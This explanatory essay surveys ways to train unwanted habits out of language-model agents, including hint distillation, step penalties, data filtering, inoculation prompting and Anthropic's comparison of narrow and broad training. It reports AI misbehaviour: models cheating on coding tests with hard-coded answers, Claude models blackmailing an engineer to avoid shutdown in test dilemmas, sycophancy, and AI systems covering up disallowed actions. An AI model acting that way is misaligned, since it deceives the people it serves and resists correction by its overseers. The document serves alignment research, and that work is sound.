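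The training loss is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Cursor doesn't publish its exact formula, but a common version for this kind of training is:

$$L = \sum_{t} \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)\, \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)}{\pi(v \mid c_t, h)}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the faulty turn and $v$ over the tokens that could come next, while $c_t$ is the context so far and $h$ is the hint. The student's probabilities are on top and the teacher's are below. Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.30 and the right one 0.60, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.88, and both leave 0.10 for everything else. The loss at that token is about 0.58, and it falls to zero once the student, without the hint, matches the teacher.

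This loss doesn't depend on comparing rollouts, so it works even if all eight rollouts in a group make the same mistake. In effect, it trains the model to behave as if a corrective line were in the prompt, even when the line isn't there.

The method can teach only what the model already does when reminded. If the hint doesn't change the model's behaviour, the teacher's and student's outputs match and there is nothing to learn. A bad hint could also do lasting damage. Anthropic was able to delete its word limit from Claude Code's prompt after four days, but if it had trained the model to act as though the limit were always there, it would have had to retrain the model. The method also requires finding the faulty turn, and Cursor doesn't explain how it does this. Cursor used the method on behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but it gives no measurements that separate the effect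 of the hints from the rest of Composer 2.5's training.

For an instruction leak, the developer might find the turn in which the agent wrote the line the detector quoted, "Designed for clients over 70". The hint could be: "Visitors haven't seen the brief. Keep notices they need, such as file limits, and leave out the client's reasons." With the hint, the model should be less likely to start the subtitle with "Designed" and more likely to write about receipts or close the heading without a subtitle.

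The model would learn mostly from those first few tokens, because once the page contains "Designed for clients over", even the hinted model will probably continue with "70". The agent may also have chosen the line much earlier, in its design notes, which would still be in the context. In that case the developer would need to add another hint at the planning stage.

### Penalties on single steps

A developer can also keep the penalty and apply it more precisely. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent review each finished rollout and list its errors. For each error, the agent gives the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step, and a program rejects any error whose quotation doesn't match. The method then sets a total penalty for the rollout, smaller than the gap in reward between success and failure, and divides it among the faulty steps. The agent's reviews get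 no reward of their own, so RL can't directly teach it to report fewer errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested this mainly on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. In one rollout, the agent had to heat a tomato and tried to use the microwave before walking over to it. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent tried again. It eventually completed the task, so a reward based only on the outcome would have reinforced the wasted steps along with the useful ones. The step-level method put 89% of the penalty on three failed attempts to heat the tomato.

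During training, the share of steps that were valid but did nothing fell from 3.0% to 1.7%. It rose from 2.6% to 3.8% with ordinary GRPO, starting from the same model, and from 2.6% to 4.8% with SEED, a rival method that trains the agent on lessons drawn from its past attempts.

This result is promising for unrewarded habits because the ordinary reward penalized invalid actions but not pointless ones. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Zhu and colleagues call the comparison observational.

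The method is less suitable for harmless habits because it weights each error by how strongly it is associated with failure. It compares successful and failed rollouts on the same task, and errors that aren't associated with failure get a weight of zero. In one of the ALFWorld models, 12 of the 20 types of error initially had a weight of zero. One of them, forgetting which places the agent had already searched, turned out to be the most common error, and it got the largest weight when the method recalculated the weights during training.

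Recalculation wouldn't help with instruction leaks. If leaky pages pass their tests as often as clean ones, the method will keep giving leaks a weight of zero, and the developer will have to set the weight by hand.

### Filtering the examples

Hints and penalties act on what the model writes during RL. If a habit comes from text the model was trained to imitate, the developer can remove that text from the training data, as OpenAI did when it filtered out creature words.

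The leak detector from the earlier examples, with its 80% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate, would make a decent filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 example pages contain leaks. The filter removes 40 of those and 19 clean pages, leaving 10 leaky pages among 941, so the share of leaky pages falls from 5% to 1.1%. The only harm from a false alarm is the loss of one good page.

A filter can't remove a habit that the model already has from pretraining. It also misses anything its designer didn't think to check, as Erik Markus Kannike found when trying to remove the typical habits of AI prose from a small open model. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (2026) describes Kannike's detector, which looks for em dashes, lists of three, constructions like "it's not X, it's Y", and words such as "delve". It adds up a weighted score for these habits per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores under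 15, and the original model averaged 121.

Kannike built a teacher from the model itself by adding a prompt that asked for plain style and, in the later rounds, making a small edit to four of the model's neurons. The teacher answered 288 prompts. Kannike kept the answers that passed the checks and trained the model to produce them without the style prompt. The first round lowered the score to about 20. Kannike then repeated the process with the improved model as part of the teacher.

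| Version | Score per 1,000 words | Answers that did what the prompt asked |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 121 | 78% |
| Second round | 9.9 | 60% |
| Third round (released) | 12.5 | 80% |

The model from the second round had the best score but wrote worse. It produced an opinion piece that never took a position and cited a study that doesn't exist. It also joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model. Kannike traced this new habit to the teacher's prompt, which had recommended joining sentences with "because, so, but, which", advice that two rounds of imitation had amplified.

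For the third round, Kannike rewrote the prompt and added checks for the new tic, for invented studies, and for whether an answer did what its task required. For example, an opinion piece had to take a position early, and an email had to open with a greeting. Only about 30% of the teacher's answers passed. Training on 161 of them reduced the new joins from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words. The lower rate is still about six times the original, if both of Kannike's figures count the same joins.

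The drop from 121 to 12.5 is too large to be chance, even though the released model's score varied between 10.2 and 12.5 across tests. But the same detector chose the training answers and scored the result, and no readers have compared the two models in a blind test. Kannike calls the new voice flat, and the model still invents names and places because every round favoured concrete detail. Kannike tested only short English prose, so the result may not apply to code or to long sessions with tools.

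The ", which" tic arose in much the same way as the reward hacking that GPT-4o-mini learned from honest solutions. In both cases, a prompt shaped the example answers, the developer removed the prompt before training, and the model learned to write as if the prompt were always there. Textual feedback relies on this effect, but the effect can carry over any part of the prompt, including parts the developer forgot.

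### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The effect also works in reverse. If training prompts ask for a bad habit, the model can learn to associate the habit with the request, which makes it less likely to show the habit when nobody asks for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to SFT data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. Ordinary SFT trains on pairs $(x, y)$ of a prompt and an answer. Inoculation prompting keeps the answer $y$ but replaces $x$ with a prompt $x'$ that requests the unwanted behaviour. Customers later use the model with ordinary prompts.

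In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on coding problems in which every example answer was a cheat. One problem asked for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor. The only visible test used the number 10, so the example function always returned 2. With ordinary prompts, the model learned to cheat in the same way on new problems.

The researchers then added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. Models trained this way cheated less and solved more problems when given ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though it was never shown an honest solution. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. Unrelated instructions were much less effective, so the benefit didn't come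 just from using different prompts in training and testing.

The wording can matter a lot. In a separate experiment, the training data taught a model to agree with users' answers to arithmetic problems. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped prevent this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Most of the instructions that worked also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the problems it was trained on.

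Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour. The stronger candidates generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The approach failed for Qwen-2-7B because none of the candidates made the untrained model cheat. The experiments covered only SFT, although the researchers describe how the method could work in RL.

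A developer could inoculate against instruction leaks by adding "Mention the client's instructions in the page's text" to the brief for every example that contains a leak. But once the developer has found those examples, they can often just delete the leaked instructions from the pages. Inoculation makes more sense when the habit appears in most of the data, or when removing it would also remove much of what the examples teach.

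### One habit at a time, or a broader change?

All of these methods require someone to notice and describe the habit first. Some critics called OpenAI's goblin fix superficial for this reason. One argued that the deeper problem was the company's poor understanding of its training process, and that developers might not get the chance to reverse a similar mistake in a far more capable system. Another commenter said the case could still help the company learn that lesson later.

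"Superficial" is a fair description of the line in Codex's prompt, but OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the data, which addressed the likely causes. The criticism of the wider process is harder to answer, because neither change would prevent another reward from favouring another odd word, and OpenAI would again have to wait for someone to notice.

#### Anthropic's comparison of narrow and broad training

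The best evidence on this question concerns much more serious behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured each one's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests.

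| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic first generated thousands of dilemmas, kept the answers in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on those answers. This had surprisingly little effect. The model improved much more when the answers explained why the good action was right. To get such answers, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while generating the data and removed them before training. This method relied on the same effect that caused Kannike's tic.

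The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 of the text, although in the advice data the user faced the hard choice and the model only gave advice. It was essential to have a model review each answer against Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, and carefully rewrite the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

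The narrow training also made progress look greater than it was, because it reduced misbehaviour on dilemmas like those in the training data but not in separate audits. Anthropic had used such data to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

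Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though this material had nothing to do with the blackmail tests. The improvement lasted through later RL.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the bad behaviour came mostly from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In unfamiliar settings, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Adding tool definitions to the chat tasks, even ones the model had no use for, substantially reduced the misbehaviour. Similarly, if a developer discourages a coding agent's stylistic habit only in chat, the agent may keep it when editing files.

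#### How far the lesson applies to harmless habits

Despite these results, some habits may not need broad training. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules). They objected to it for blackmail because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a much wider failure. The habit of mentioning goblins is probably a narrow problem, so removing it shouldn't require improving the model's character.

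Training against a single failure can also generalize further than Anthropic's narrow training did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

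The outcome probably differed in part because these agents had to improve several benchmarks for each failure at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the details of one test. Still, the results show only that a repair can cover many forms of the same failure, not that repairing deception, for example, also makes a model less sycophantic.

Broad training has a mixed record too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improved scores on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

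Knowing the cause of a behaviour would help a developer choose between a narrow repair and a broader one. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now puts much more effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The incidents that prompted this shift were far more serious than a verbal tic and included attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Even when the cause is known, it can be hard to predict how far a repair will generalise. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in *Alignment and distrust* as calling generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

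Instruction leaks may be a narrow habit, like the goblins, or one symptom of a general failure to keep track of who will read a text. That failure could also explain code comments addressed to the user and final reports full of private shorthand.

A developer could test this by training one copy of a model with a penalty on leaks and another on varied examples of writing for different readers, each with reasons for what it includes and leaves out. If the second copy improved on all three faults and the first only on leaks, the broader training would be worth doing. If the second copy still leaked, the developer would have good reason to keep the penalty.
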